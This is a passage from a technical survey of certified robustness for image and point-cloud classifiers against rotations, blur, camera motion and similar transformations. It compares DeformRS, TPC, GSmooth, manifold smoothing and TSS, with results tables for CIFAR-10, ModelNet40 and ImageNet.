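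### Adding displacements before resampling

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) describes a deformation by how far it displaces each pixel. The pixel at position p takes the original image's value at p + v(p), interpolated from the nearest pixels, where v is the field of displacements. The field for a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 numbers, two for each of its 1,024 pixels. For rotation, scaling or translation, one or two parameters determine the whole field.

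The defender smooths the classifier by adding random noise ε to the displacements. If the attacker adds displacements ψ, the base classifier receives the original image read at p + ψ + ε. The software adds the two displacements before interpolating and interpolates only once, so composition is exact by definition and the familiar radius formulas apply to the length of ψ. The defender can instead add noise to the transformation's parameters. For rotation, Alfarra and colleagues draw an angle uniformly between −λ and λ, which certifies every angle up to λ(pA − pB).

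This certificate covers a different attack from the one in TSS. It assumes that the classifier has the original image and combines the attacker's displacements with its own. Li and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies an image that has already been transformed, so a defender who deforms it has to interpolate a second time. DeformRS certifies rotation with the calculation that Fischer and colleagues found unreliable when an image is rotated twice, except that it uses uniform noise. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not directly comparable with either method because the threat model differs.

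For some deformations, even perfect interpolation would not make the two attacks equivalent. Scaling by a factor of 1.2 and then by 1.1 scales the image by 1.32 in total, but adding the two changes gives 1.3. The same problem affects affine deformations, which combine rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in six parameters. DeformRS fits better when the attack and the noise enter the same rendering step, for example when an attacker controls the settings of a simulator.

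On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues certified 91.8% of images for rotations of up to 10° and 90.3% for scaling by up to 20%, which is 28 and 32 points above the figures they list for TSS. For shifts of up to five pixels, the lead was only four points. TSS has to deal with resampling for rotation and scaling but not for whole-pixel shifts, so much of the lead probably comes from certifying against an easier attack. Their single affine certificate covered combinations of rotations of up to 10°, scaling by up to 20% and shifts of about five pixels for 50.4% of images.

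Noise on the full displacement field gives a far weaker guarantee. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels, but this radius limits the length of the whole field, treated as a single vector. Spread evenly over 1,024 pixels, it allows each one to move by only a sixteenth of a pixel. Certifying a two-pixel shift of the entire image would require a radius of 64. As with pixel noise and brightness, most of the guarantee covers unnatural changes.

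Alfarra and colleagues therefore also build fields from a few smooth waves, which need only eight parameters and make the image ripple. They certified 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.2 in these parameters. The deformations within that radius are hard to describe in words, so they show examples.

### Point clouds, which need no interpolation

A point cloud is a list of the three-dimensional coordinates of points on an object's surface, such as a laser scanner produces. Software rotates the object by multiplying each point's coordinates by a rotation matrix, and the rotated points, unlike an image's pixels, don't have to lie on a fixed grid. Two rotations by 15° about the same axis therefore give the same points as one rotation by 30°, apart from tiny rounding errors.

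Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, extend TSS to such data. They call resolvable transformations composable and differentially resolvable ones indirectly composable, and keep the name additive. Rotation about a fixed axis is additive, and so is twisting, which turns each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height. A twist leaves the heights unchanged, so the angles of two twists add up at every point. One vote over random angles is then enough to certify a range of angles.

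The table shows their certified accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of objects in 40 categories, with 64 points per object. DeepG3D is a deterministic verifier that bounds the network's output with linear functions. A dash means DeepG3D could not handle the range.

| Transformation | Range | TPC | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
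| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| | ±0.5 | 66.0% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 5° | 78.5% | – |
| | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |

Extending rotation about the vertical axis from 20° to a full circle lowers the score by only three points. One vote still covers the whole circle, but resampling means TSS needs hundreds of votes for a much narrower range of image rotations.

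Rotations of a point cloud about arbitrary axes don't combine by a simple rule. Two such rotations always make a third, but its axis and angle depend in a complicated way on both rotations and their order. Chu and colleagues therefore add noise to the coordinates and cover the range with sampled rotations, as TSS does for images. Certified accuracy falls to 55.5% for a range of only 15°. Some of that drop may be because tilted objects are harder to recognise.

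This covering method is also easier for point clouds than for images. A rotation moves a point by at most the angle in radians times its distance from the centre. If 64 points are scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, rotating them by half a degree moves the whole cloud by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.07. Their classifier certified 70.8% of objects at a radius of 0.1. For an image, the corresponding bound depends on the contrast around every pixel.

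Tapering, which widens an object towards one end, does not compose even in exact arithmetic. It multiplies the horizontal coordinates of a point at height z by 1 + θz. Two tapers multiply them by

(1 + αz)(1 + βz) = 1 + (α + β)z + αβz²,

and no single taper produces the last term. However, the distance between neighbouring tapers is easy to bound. If the classifier has a certified radius of 0.05 at every sample, 41 samples cover the range of ±0.5 for a 64-point cloud.

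The comparison with DeepG3D also depends on the number of points in the cloud. For rotations of ±3°, DeepG3D certified 79.1% of objects with 64 points but only 32.3% with 1,024, because its bounds lose precision as the network grows. TPC certified 90.5% with 1,024 points, since a larger cloud helps the classifier and the proof uses only the classifier's votes. However, TPC's certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, while DeepG3D's are certain.

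All these guarantees assume that the attacker moves a fixed set of points. Chu and colleagues motivate their work with attackers who change the position or orientation of a laser scanner on a car. But a scanner that has moved hits different spots on the object and may pick up a side that was hidden before, so the certificate does not cover the new set of points.

### A camera moving through a scene

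When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a 10-centimetre move shifts an object one metre away by 50 pixels and an object five metres away by 10. The move also reveals parts of the background that nearby objects had hidden. The original photograph alone therefore does not contain enough information to compute the new view.

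Hanjiang Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, replace the photograph with a dense point cloud of the whole room, from which software can compute the view from any camera position. They add noise to the camera's position. Movements along one axis add exactly because the software renders each view afresh. They certified 81.7% for movements of up to 10 centimetres in either direction along the line of sight, and also tested the method on a robot arm carrying a camera.

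As in DeformRS, the attack and the noise combine before the image exists. A defender with a single photograph cannot add a random camera movement to it. To run the smoothed classifier, the defender would need either to have the map of the room or to move the camera and take more pictures. A robot can move its camera, though this takes time.

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), by the same lead author, removes this requirement by adding noise to the pixels instead of the camera's position. It divides the range of movement into small intervals and bounds how much the image can change within each, much as TSS does for rotation. The classifier then needs only the photograph, and the map is needed only to calculate the certificate. The method certified about 80% of images using 30% of the rendered views. Both methods' guarantees apply to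 views computed from the map, so they do not extend to a room where the furniture or lighting has changed.

Deterministic verifiers can also handle camera movement, but on a far smaller scale. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* presents the first such method, which also uses dense point clouds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a camera-movement benchmark with images of 32 by 56 pixels and networks of four or six convolutional layers. Its example movements are a rotation of 0.00025° and a shift of 0.01 millimetres, which is one ten-thousandth of the 10 centimetres certified by smoothing.

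Durand and colleagues' verifier for flat scenes needs no map, because the plane's position determines the distance to every point on it. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this line of work to robots that act on what they see, so the proof must bound the robot's action instead of a label.

### A network that imitates the transformation

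Some changes are easy to program but have no convenient formula. Zoom blur averages an image over several magnifications, and rotational blur averages it over several angles. Defocus blur spreads each point into a disc, and two such blurs in a row do not spread it into another disc. Hao, Ying and colleagues handle these cases in *GSmooth* by training a neural network to imitate the transformation. The imitation has the form

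H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the transformation parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image x, and H turns the sum of the two codes back into an image.

To classify an image, the defender runs it through this network many times. Each run uses a random parameter with standard deviation σ₁ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the sum of the codes. The base classifier then labels the resulting images.

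The two kinds of noise cover different parts of an attack. When the attacker changes the parameter ξ, the code of the attacked image y_ξ changes too. In practice, F₁ is linear, with slope A₁. If the code of the attacked image also changed at the rate A₁, the random parameter could absorb the whole attack, as for an additive transformation. The noise on the codes has to cover whatever remains. Treating both as ordinary Gaussian shifts gives the certified radius

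R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M*),

where M* is the largest value over the range of

√(1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(y_ξ)/∂ξ − A₁‖² / σ₂²).

Suppose σ₁ is 0.5, σ₂ is 0.1 and pA is 0.99, with pB = 1 − pA. The radius is 1.16 if nothing remains for the second kind of noise to cover, and it falls to 0.82 if the remaining rate of change has a norm of 0.2.

Wider noise on the codes would reduce M*, but it also damages the image. For rotational blur on CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified between 45.5% and 48.4% of images with σ₂ = 0.1, for every σ₁ they tried from 0.1 to 0.75. With σ₂ = 0.25, they certified less than 19%.

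The next table gives their main results. The ranges are in units of each transformation's own severity parameter.

| Transformation | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |

No other method in their comparison has results for these four. The covering method of TSS would apply in principle, but it would first need a bound on how fast the image changes under each transformation. Where TSS has such a bound, it does better than GSmooth, which certified 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° and 54.3% for scaling by up to 30%, about five points less than TSS in each case.

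Hao and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 45.0% for rotational blur and 25.5% for defocus blur, so certified accuracy could not rise much without a better classifier. An ordinary network scored 33.1% and 16.6% under the same attacks.

The main risk to the guarantee is that the network only imitates the blur, while an attacker will use the real one. A further theorem in *GSmooth* accounts for this error. If the real and imitated images are always less than ε apart, the radius shrinks from R to R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitating network but not on the classifier. The certificate holds only if ε is a true upper bound for the image in question and for every parameter in the range, which cannot be established by measuring the error on sampled images.

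Reducing the radius by a percentage is also hard to justify. The imitation error shifts the code of the image, and the noise on the codes has to cover that shift even if the attack is very weak. By the usual Gaussian argument, the error should therefore reduce the radius by a fixed amount, which could eliminate a small radius. Hao and colleagues also find M* by numerical search, so the certified radius is too large if the search misses the largest value.

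Some deterministic verifiers use a generative model to define the change. Moving through the model's latent space, its internal description of images, gradually alters the picture, for example by turning a head. The verifier bounds the classifier's output over all the images along that path. The proof covers only images that the model can generate, which may not include a real photograph of the same head.

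### Noise shaped by similar images

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, estimate from data how images like the given one tend to vary, rather than specifying a transformation. For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar training images by pixel distance, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they differ most. It adds Gaussian smoothing noise along these directions, with more noise where the neighbours vary more.

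Rescaling each direction by its spread turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise, so the usual proof applies and gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the original pixel space, the certified set is an ellipsoid around x that extends a distance r·s along a direction in which the neighbours have standard deviation s.

This differs from a guarantee for a named transformation. Niazi and colleagues give the example of a lesion in an X-ray being slightly larger or smaller. A certificate for that change would state a range of sizes, and a doctor could check whether a given case falls within it. The ellipsoid has no such description, so the only way to learn whether it contains a particular change is to compute the changed image and test it.

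Most real changes will fall outside the ellipsoid, because 500 images vary around their average in at most 499 directions, while the photographs in the experiments have 150,528 pixel values. The ellipsoid has zero width in every other direction, so it doesn't cover any change with even a tiny component in one of them. Rounding an image to 8 bits usually adds such a component.

The main test was to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. With σ = 1, ordinary pixel noise certified 45% of 100 test images and the new method 86%. The 45% is misleading because the classifier labelled nearly every face as not smiling. The comparison is also uneven because, at the same σ, the typical length of ordinary noise is about six times that of the new method's noise. Niazi and colleagues therefore ran further tests with equal amounts of noise.

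| Smoothing noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel noise | 45% | 45% |
| Pixel noise, reduced to the same length as the new method's | 80% | 47% |
| Equal noise along the estimated directions only | 89% | 82% |
| Noise scaled to the neighbours' variation | 91% | 86% |

Most of the advantage at σ = 1 comes from keeping the noise within the estimated directions, and scaling it to the neighbours' variation adds four percentage points. These percentages are also less informative than the certified accuracies of other methods, because they count every correctly classified image with a certificate of any size instead of requiring the certificate to cover a stated range. With only 100 noisy copies per image, the radius r cannot exceed about 1.5σ.

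The method also worked for labelling the parts of a face pixel by pixel. At σ = 0.5, it certified 84.3% of pixels, compared with 26.9% for ordinary noise. Certifying one image took about 26 seconds in one typical run, much of it spent finding and comparing the neighbours.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate does not cover a defender who receives only the altered image z. The proof fixes the shape of the noise at the one estimated for the original image x. Without x, the defender has to estimate the noise from z, whose neighbours may differ in other ways, and this gives a different smoothed classifier. Niazi and colleagues state that they hold the noise fixed, and they cite earlier work showing that noise that varies with the input can invalidate a certificate unless it changes slowly. They also prove that the ellipsoid approaches an ideal shape for the data as the number of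 nearby images grows, but this does not show that the prediction stays the same when the defender estimates the noise again.

The estimate also relies on pixel distance to identify similar images. This is reasonable for CelebA, where the faces are aligned, but two ordinary photographs of the same object can be far apart in pixel distance because the object is in a different place in each. Niazi and colleagues leave that case to further research.

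## Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Most of the certificates described so far are for images 28 or 32 pixels across. ImageNet photographs are harder to certify because nearest-sample distances tend to grow with image size and the classifier must choose among a thousand classes instead of ten. The TSS method of Li and colleagues certified 70.0% of ImageNet test images for brightness changes of up to 40%, but only 30.4% for rotations of up to 30°.

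### Certificates against random rotations

Fischer and colleagues earlier certified ImageNet rotations by voting over random angles, adding pixel noise to cover the composition error. They estimated that error from ten random angles instead of bounding it over all angles, so the percentages below hold only against an attacker who picks rotations at random. They report that the full calculation gives similar values, so the worst-case percentages may not be much lower, though this is unproven.

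| Images | Error bound E | Share of images the bound covers | Angles sampled | Certified at 0° | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.95 for all images | 75% | 50 | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 for all images | 97% | 50 | 23% | 19% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 for all images | 99% | 50 | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| ImageNet | per image, 0.86 on average | – | 50 | 31% | 25% | 11% |
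| ImageNet | per image, 0.86 on average | – | 200 | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 for all images | 97% | 50 | 74% | 72% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 for all images | 99% | 50 | 64% | 62% | 50% |

When a single bound is used for the whole dataset, the result depends heavily on how many images the bound must hold for. The 12% figure uses a bound of 0.95, which may fail for a quarter of all photographs. A bound of 1.20 holds for nearly all of them but makes each angle harder to pass. With pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5, the share of noisy copies that must agree at an angle rises from 97.1% to 99.2%.

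Bounds calculated for each image separately avoid this trade-off and give the best certified accuracy, 16% at 30°. This result took 200 random angles. With 50 angles, the certificate for 30° allows only one failure, and certified accuracy was 11%.

Restricted ImageNet sorts a subset of ImageNet's photographs into ten classes. With the same image size and error bounds, certified accuracy at 30° is 50%, compared with 6% on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base classifier's robustness, rather than image size, limits their method. Their base network classified 78% of Restricted ImageNet images correctly but only 38% of ImageNet images. Noise can easily hide the details that distinguish two of a thousand classes while leaving it clear which of ten classes a photograph belongs to.

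### The TSS experiments

Li and colleagues removed the restriction to random attacks, so their certificates cover every parameter in the stated range. Each certificate has an error probability of 0.1%. They drew 500 test images at random, cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels and used a ResNet-50 as the base classifier throughout.

The researchers started from existing networks and trained each one for only two more passes through the data. For blur, translation, brightness and contrast, they used an ordinary ResNet-50. For rotation and scaling, they used a ResNet-50 that others had already trained to withstand Gaussian pixel noise. They did not tune the training and expect that better training would improve the results.

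They also attacked both the smoothed classifiers and an undefended ResNet-50 in three ways. The first attack tries 100 random parameters from the range. The second does the same but favours the two ends of the range, where they expected more mistakes. The third starts from such parameters and adjusts each for ten steps to increase the network's error, but it does not work for whole-pixel translation. An attack succeeds on an image if any of its 100 attempts succeeds. The last two columns of the table give the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

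| Transformation | Range | TSS, certified | TSS, clean | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | squared blur radius up to 10, translation up to 10 pixels, ±20% for the others | 32.8% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
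| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The undefended network's clean accuracy was 74.4%.

With a sample of 500 images, a certified accuracy of 30.4% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points in either direction, and the margin at 50% is slightly larger. The error probability of the certificates adds little uncertainty by comparison. Comparisons between networks are somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest, because Li and colleagues tested all the networks on the same images.

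### Where the accuracy goes

An image may lack a certificate because the classifier mislabels the original, because an attack changes the classifier's answer, or because the proof is too conservative. Comparing the columns separates these causes.

For brightness, the losses in accuracy are small. Clean accuracy is 2.2 points below that of the undefended network, and the certificate covers all but two of the images still classified correctly under attack. For blur, certified accuracy is again nearly as high as accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy falls by 15 points. The classifier has to vote on blurred copies of every image, and some photographs are hard to recognise when blurred.

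Translation has the largest gap, 19 points, between accuracy under the last attack tried (69.2%) and certified accuracy (50.0%). The classifier's true robustness could lie anywhere between the two. At the stated noise level, a certificate requires at least 99.96% of the shifted copies to get the same label, so an image that is never misclassified in practice can easily fail to be certified. Trying every whole-pixel shift certified only 43.2% of images, so voting over random shifts seems to have made the classifier more robust, as on CIFAR-10.

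The gap for contrast and brightness together is 7 points, some of which probably comes from the loose two-step argument for contrast. When blur and translation are added, clean accuracy is 13 points below that of the undefended network, the attacks lower it by another 14, and certified accuracy is 15 points lower still.

### Rotation: a proof without a measured gain

Under the strongest attack on each model, TSS classified 37.8% of rotated images correctly and the undefended network 37.0%. This is a difference of four images out of 500, so the experiments give no evidence that TSS is harder to fool by rotation than an ordinary network. For blur, TSS classified 52.6% correctly and the undefended network only 8.2%, so smoothing greatly improved accuracy under attack as well as providing a proof of robustness.

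The proof for rotation is still useful because it guarantees, apart from the small statistical risk, that no rotation within 30° can bring the accuracy of TSS on these images below 30.4%. The undefended network has no such guarantee. Its accuracy fell to 47.8% with ten random rotations per image, 40.0% with 100, and 37.0% under the third attack, and a finer search might find more failures.

The result for scaling is less favourable, with the certified TSS classifier keeping 36.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.8% for the undefended network. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling does little damage to an undefended ImageNet network, while certification lowers clean accuracy. When the attack also changes brightness, TSS is more accurate than the undefended network.

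| Attack | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| with brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| with brightness ±20% and pixel noise up to 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| with brightness ±30% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| with brightness ±30% and pixel noise up to 0.05 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 4.8% |

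The attacker chooses the pixel noise in this table, which has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.05. Adding it lowers the certified accuracy for rotation by only 0.2 points, compared with 6 points on CIFAR-10. The smoothing noise on ImageNet has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times as large as on CIFAR-10, so a perturbation of length 0.05 is small in comparison.

An experiment by Fischer and colleagues suggests that most of the accuracy lost to rotation comes from requiring a proof. They tested BaseSPT, which votes over random rotations without adding pixel noise, on an ordinary ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 76%. Attacks with rotations of up to 30° lowered the unsmoothed network's accuracy to 56%, while voting kept it at 76%. For shifts of up to 20 pixels along each axis, voting raised accuracy under attack from 65% to 75%. As on the smaller datasets, the attack targeted the network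 without the vote, so these figures probably overstate the defence's strength. Even so, voting over angles seems to help considerably on ImageNet with little loss of accuracy, although it provides no certificate.

### Why pixel noise costs more accuracy

TSS certifies rotation and scaling by adding noise to the pixels, and Li and colleagues tested three noise levels. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate, calculated as certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

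| Transformation | Pixel noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 18% |
| | 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 66% |
| | 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 62% |
| Scaling ±30% | 0.25 | 58.8% | 7.2% | 12% |
| | 0.5 | 50.8% | 26.4% | 52% |
| | 1.0 | 33.8% | 17.4% | 51% |

At σ = 0.25, the classifier recognises more images than at higher noise levels but can certify few of them. The certified radius cannot exceed about 3σ, or 0.75, so no image with a larger bound on its nearest-sample distance can be certified. Raising σ to 0.5 doubles this limit and triples the certified accuracy for rotation. Raising it to 1.0 brings no further benefit, because clean accuracy keeps falling while the share of correctly classified images that can be certified stops rising.

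Smoothing over brightness reduces accuracy far less than smoothing with pixel noise. A random brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel, so edges and textures remain unchanged. Pixel noise changes each of the 150,528 values independently. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has a length of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, but the certificate it provides reaches a distance of only about 1.5. Nearly all of the noise is in directions in which no rotation would move the image, yet it still obscures detail.

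Pixel noise explains only part of the loss. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which had to withstand only pixel noise, had clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% at the same three noise levels. The rotation networks are about 11 points lower at each level. Of the 28 points lost at σ = 0.5, roughly 17 would then come from the noise and 11 from everything else, including the circular mask and the training on rotated images. This division is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently.

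A smaller bound on the nearest-sample distance would allow less noise, as it did on CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels, so the bound is much larger and sampling each additional angle takes much more computation.

Certifying against contrast changes does not require pixel noise, and wider smoothing noise improved certified accuracy. For contrast changes of ±40%, certified accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.6% and then 65.0% as the smoothing noise increased from 0.3 to 0.4 and then 0.5. Clean accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 68.6%.

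### Wider ranges than planned

Real changes in an image may exceed the range a defender planned for, so Li and colleagues certified the same classifiers again over wider ranges. This requires a new calculation because a certificate for 30° does not cover a 35° rotation. To make the attacks stronger, they added brightness changes of ±20% to rotation, ±30% to scaling and ±40% to contrast.

| Transformation | Ranges | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
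|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius | 36, 40, 44 | 51.6%, 50.0%, 48.8% | 52.6%, 51.2%, 49.8% | 8.2%, 7.2%, 6.2% |
| Brightness | 40%, 45%, 50% | 70.0%, 69.8%, 69.6% | 70.4%, 70.2%, 70.0% | 18.4%, 10.0%, 5.2% |
| Contrast, with brightness | 40%, 45%, 50% | 61.4%, 55.8%, 45.0% | 68.4%, 68.2%, 67.6% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Rotation, with brightness | 30°, 35°, 45° | 26.8%, 26.2%, 21.8% | 36.8%, 36.4%, 33.4% | 21.2%, 19.4%, 16.2% |
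| Scaling, with brightness | 30%, 40%, 50% | 23.4%, 18.4%, 11.6% | 36.0%, 32.4%, 26.6% | 8.8%, 8.8%, 7.0% |

Certified accuracy for brightness and blur hardly changes as the transformations get stronger. For rotation, it changes little up to 35°, the largest angle in the training data, then falls by four points at 45°. It declines faster for scaling and has halved at 50%. Shrinking a photograph to half its width and height removes three-quarters of its pixels, which makes it harder both to recognise and to certify.

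For contrast, certified accuracy falls by 16 points while accuracy under attack falls by less than one. The classifier stays about as robust, but the proof requires an increasingly unanimous vote. The certified accuracy at 50% is higher than the stated settings should allow. The formulas of Li and colleagues require a vote share above 0.99997 when contrast is halved and brightness shifts by 40%, but 100,000 copies can establish at most 0.99993. They must have used more copies or a slightly easier range than they state.

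### Corruptions that no certificate covers

Li and colleagues also tested whether certified classifiers handle unforeseen changes better. They used ImageNet-C, a version of the test set with artificial corruptions such as snow, fog and pixelation, and included all 19 types at the highest severity. They compared the TSS classifier built for blur, translation, brightness and contrast together with an undefended network and one trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each image and provides no certificate.

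| Corruption | Undefended | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 19.6% | 39.2% | 55.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 11.2% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| Defocus blur | 14.0% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Motion blur | 14.2% | 25.2% | 11.4% |
| Fog | 24.0% | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Colour saturation | 41.6% | 43.4% | 25.8% |
| Brightness | 56.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

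On average, TSS is 3.6 points better than no defence and 3.8 points worse than AugMix. More than four-fifths of its gain over the undefended network comes from pixelation and Gaussian blur. Both remove fine detail, and a classifier trained on blurred images has learned to classify images without it. TSS beats the undefended network on only 11 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, although Li and colleagues write that it does so on almost all of them.

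The brightness result is surprising because the training included brightness changes. Li and colleagues suggest the corruption is so severe that even people struggle with these images. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the undefended network classified 56.8% of them correctly.

TSS smoothing could not certify any ImageNet images against the four combined transformations when applied to the AugMix network or the undefended one. Smoothing can certify a prediction only if the base classifier already makes it consistently on randomly transformed copies of the image, and these networks had not learned to do so.

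### Later results on ImageNet

Korzh and colleagues tested their method, General Lipschitz, on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and they reran TSS and GSmooth in their own setup. The table lists the transformations and combinations for which they report results from at least two of these methods. The last column gives the original TSS figures where the range matches.

| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS, run by Korzh and colleagues | GSmooth, run by Korzh and colleagues | TSS, original figures |
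|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 70.0% |
| Contrast | ±40% | 68% | – | 67% | 63.6% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 62% | 59% | 62% | 61.4% |
| Blur | parameter from 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% | 0% | – |
| Translation | ±56 pixels per axis | 49% | 28% | 45% | – |
| Brightness and translation | ±20%, ±56 pixels per axis | 46% | 2% | – | – |

For brightness, and for contrast combined with brightness, all the figures are within three points of each other. That is less than the margin of error for 500 images, so no method is clearly better than the others.

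The blur results for GSmooth are a reason to treat such comparisons with caution. *GSmooth* reports 67.4% certified accuracy for Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10, but Korzh and colleagues, who developed a rival method, obtained 0% for GSmooth on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their test probably used unsuitable settings for GSmooth.

General Lipschitz certified 66% of images against gamma correction, both for exponents between 1 and 2 and for exponents between 0.5 and 1. The earlier Rayleigh smoothing method of Muravev and Petiushko certified 54% and 61%, respectively. General Lipschitz also certified 62% against gamma correction combined with contrast, for which there was no earlier result to compare.

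Combinations that include translation remain difficult. For contrast changes of ±20% with shifts of up to 25 pixels per axis, General Lipschitz certified 9% of images. Korzh and colleagues explain that this much random variation often leaves the correct class with less than half of the votes. For blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, the method certified 20%. TSS, which is older, has the stronger result, having certified 32.8% over a larger range of every parameter.

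None of this work improves the result for rotation. General Lipschitz handles only resolvable transformations, which exclude rotation and scaling. *GSmooth*'s main experiments test rotation on MNIST and the small CIFAR images, where its certified accuracy was lower than that of TSS. DeformRS assumes an easier attack, in which the rotation and the smoothing noise combine before any interpolation, so its rotation figures are not directly comparable.

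In 2026, Niazi and colleagues reported high certified accuracies on ImageNet, but against a different kind of change. They convert each image into a list of concept activations, numbers that describe what the picture contains, and add the smoothing noise to that list. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.8% with noise shaped by similar examples and 0% with ordinary noise. At σ = 1, the figures were 47.2% and 0%. The guarantee covers certain changes to the activations. It doesn't bound how much rotating the photograph would change them, so the result can't be converted into a range of angles.

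The 30.4% that Li and colleagues certified in 2021 is therefore the highest of these figures for arbitrary rotations within 30°. Few later methods attempted this test, and the figure may no longer be the record. The TSS certificate for rotation works with any classifier that withstands pixel noise, and such classifiers have become much better, largely because newer systems remove the noise before classifying the image. Using one of these systems in TSS should raise the result without changing the proof, provided that the denoiser also works on rotated and masked photographs.

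## What the guarantee costs and leaves out

Computing a TSS certificate for rotation requires the original image, so the defender certifies a test set before deploying the classifier. After that, each incoming image needs only a vote, which takes fairly little compute, but the user never receives a certificate for that image.

### Certifying a test set and answering a query

Li and colleagues write that certifying an ImageNet image takes around 3 to 33 minutes. Their detailed figures, measured on one graphics processor, range from 45 seconds to 39 minutes.

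| Transformation | Noisy or transformed copies, as stated | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100,000 | 45 s |
| Blur | 100,000 | 46 s |
| Translation | 100,000 | 162 s |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | 100,000 | 238 s |
| Contrast and brightness | 100,000 | 326 s |
| Scaling | up to 10,000 at each sampled scale | 1,201 s |
| Rotation | up to 10,000 at each sampled angle | 2,358 s |

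At the speed given for rotation, certifying the 500 test images would take one processor nearly two weeks, and certifying all 50,000 would take almost four years. The work splits easily across many processors because the votes at different angles are independent. A defender who replaces the classifier can reuse the distance bounds and repeat only the votes.

Certifying against contrast and brightness changes together takes seven times as long as certifying against blur, although both use the same type of network and supposedly the same number of copies. If the blur experiments used only about 10,000 copies, that would explain both the shorter time and why the narrowest blur noise certified no ImageNet images.

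Prediction is much faster than certification. For rotation, TSS needs only one vote over noisy copies of the image, and a vote over 100 copies takes a fraction of a second. Voting over random angles takes longer because software has to rotate every copy. Fischer and colleagues needed 5.4 seconds for a vote over 1,000 rotations of an ImageNet image. Certifying an image took them about 100 seconds with 50 angles and 400 seconds with 200. Estimating a separate composition error for each image added 74 seconds on a large server, or 766 seconds on their usual machine.

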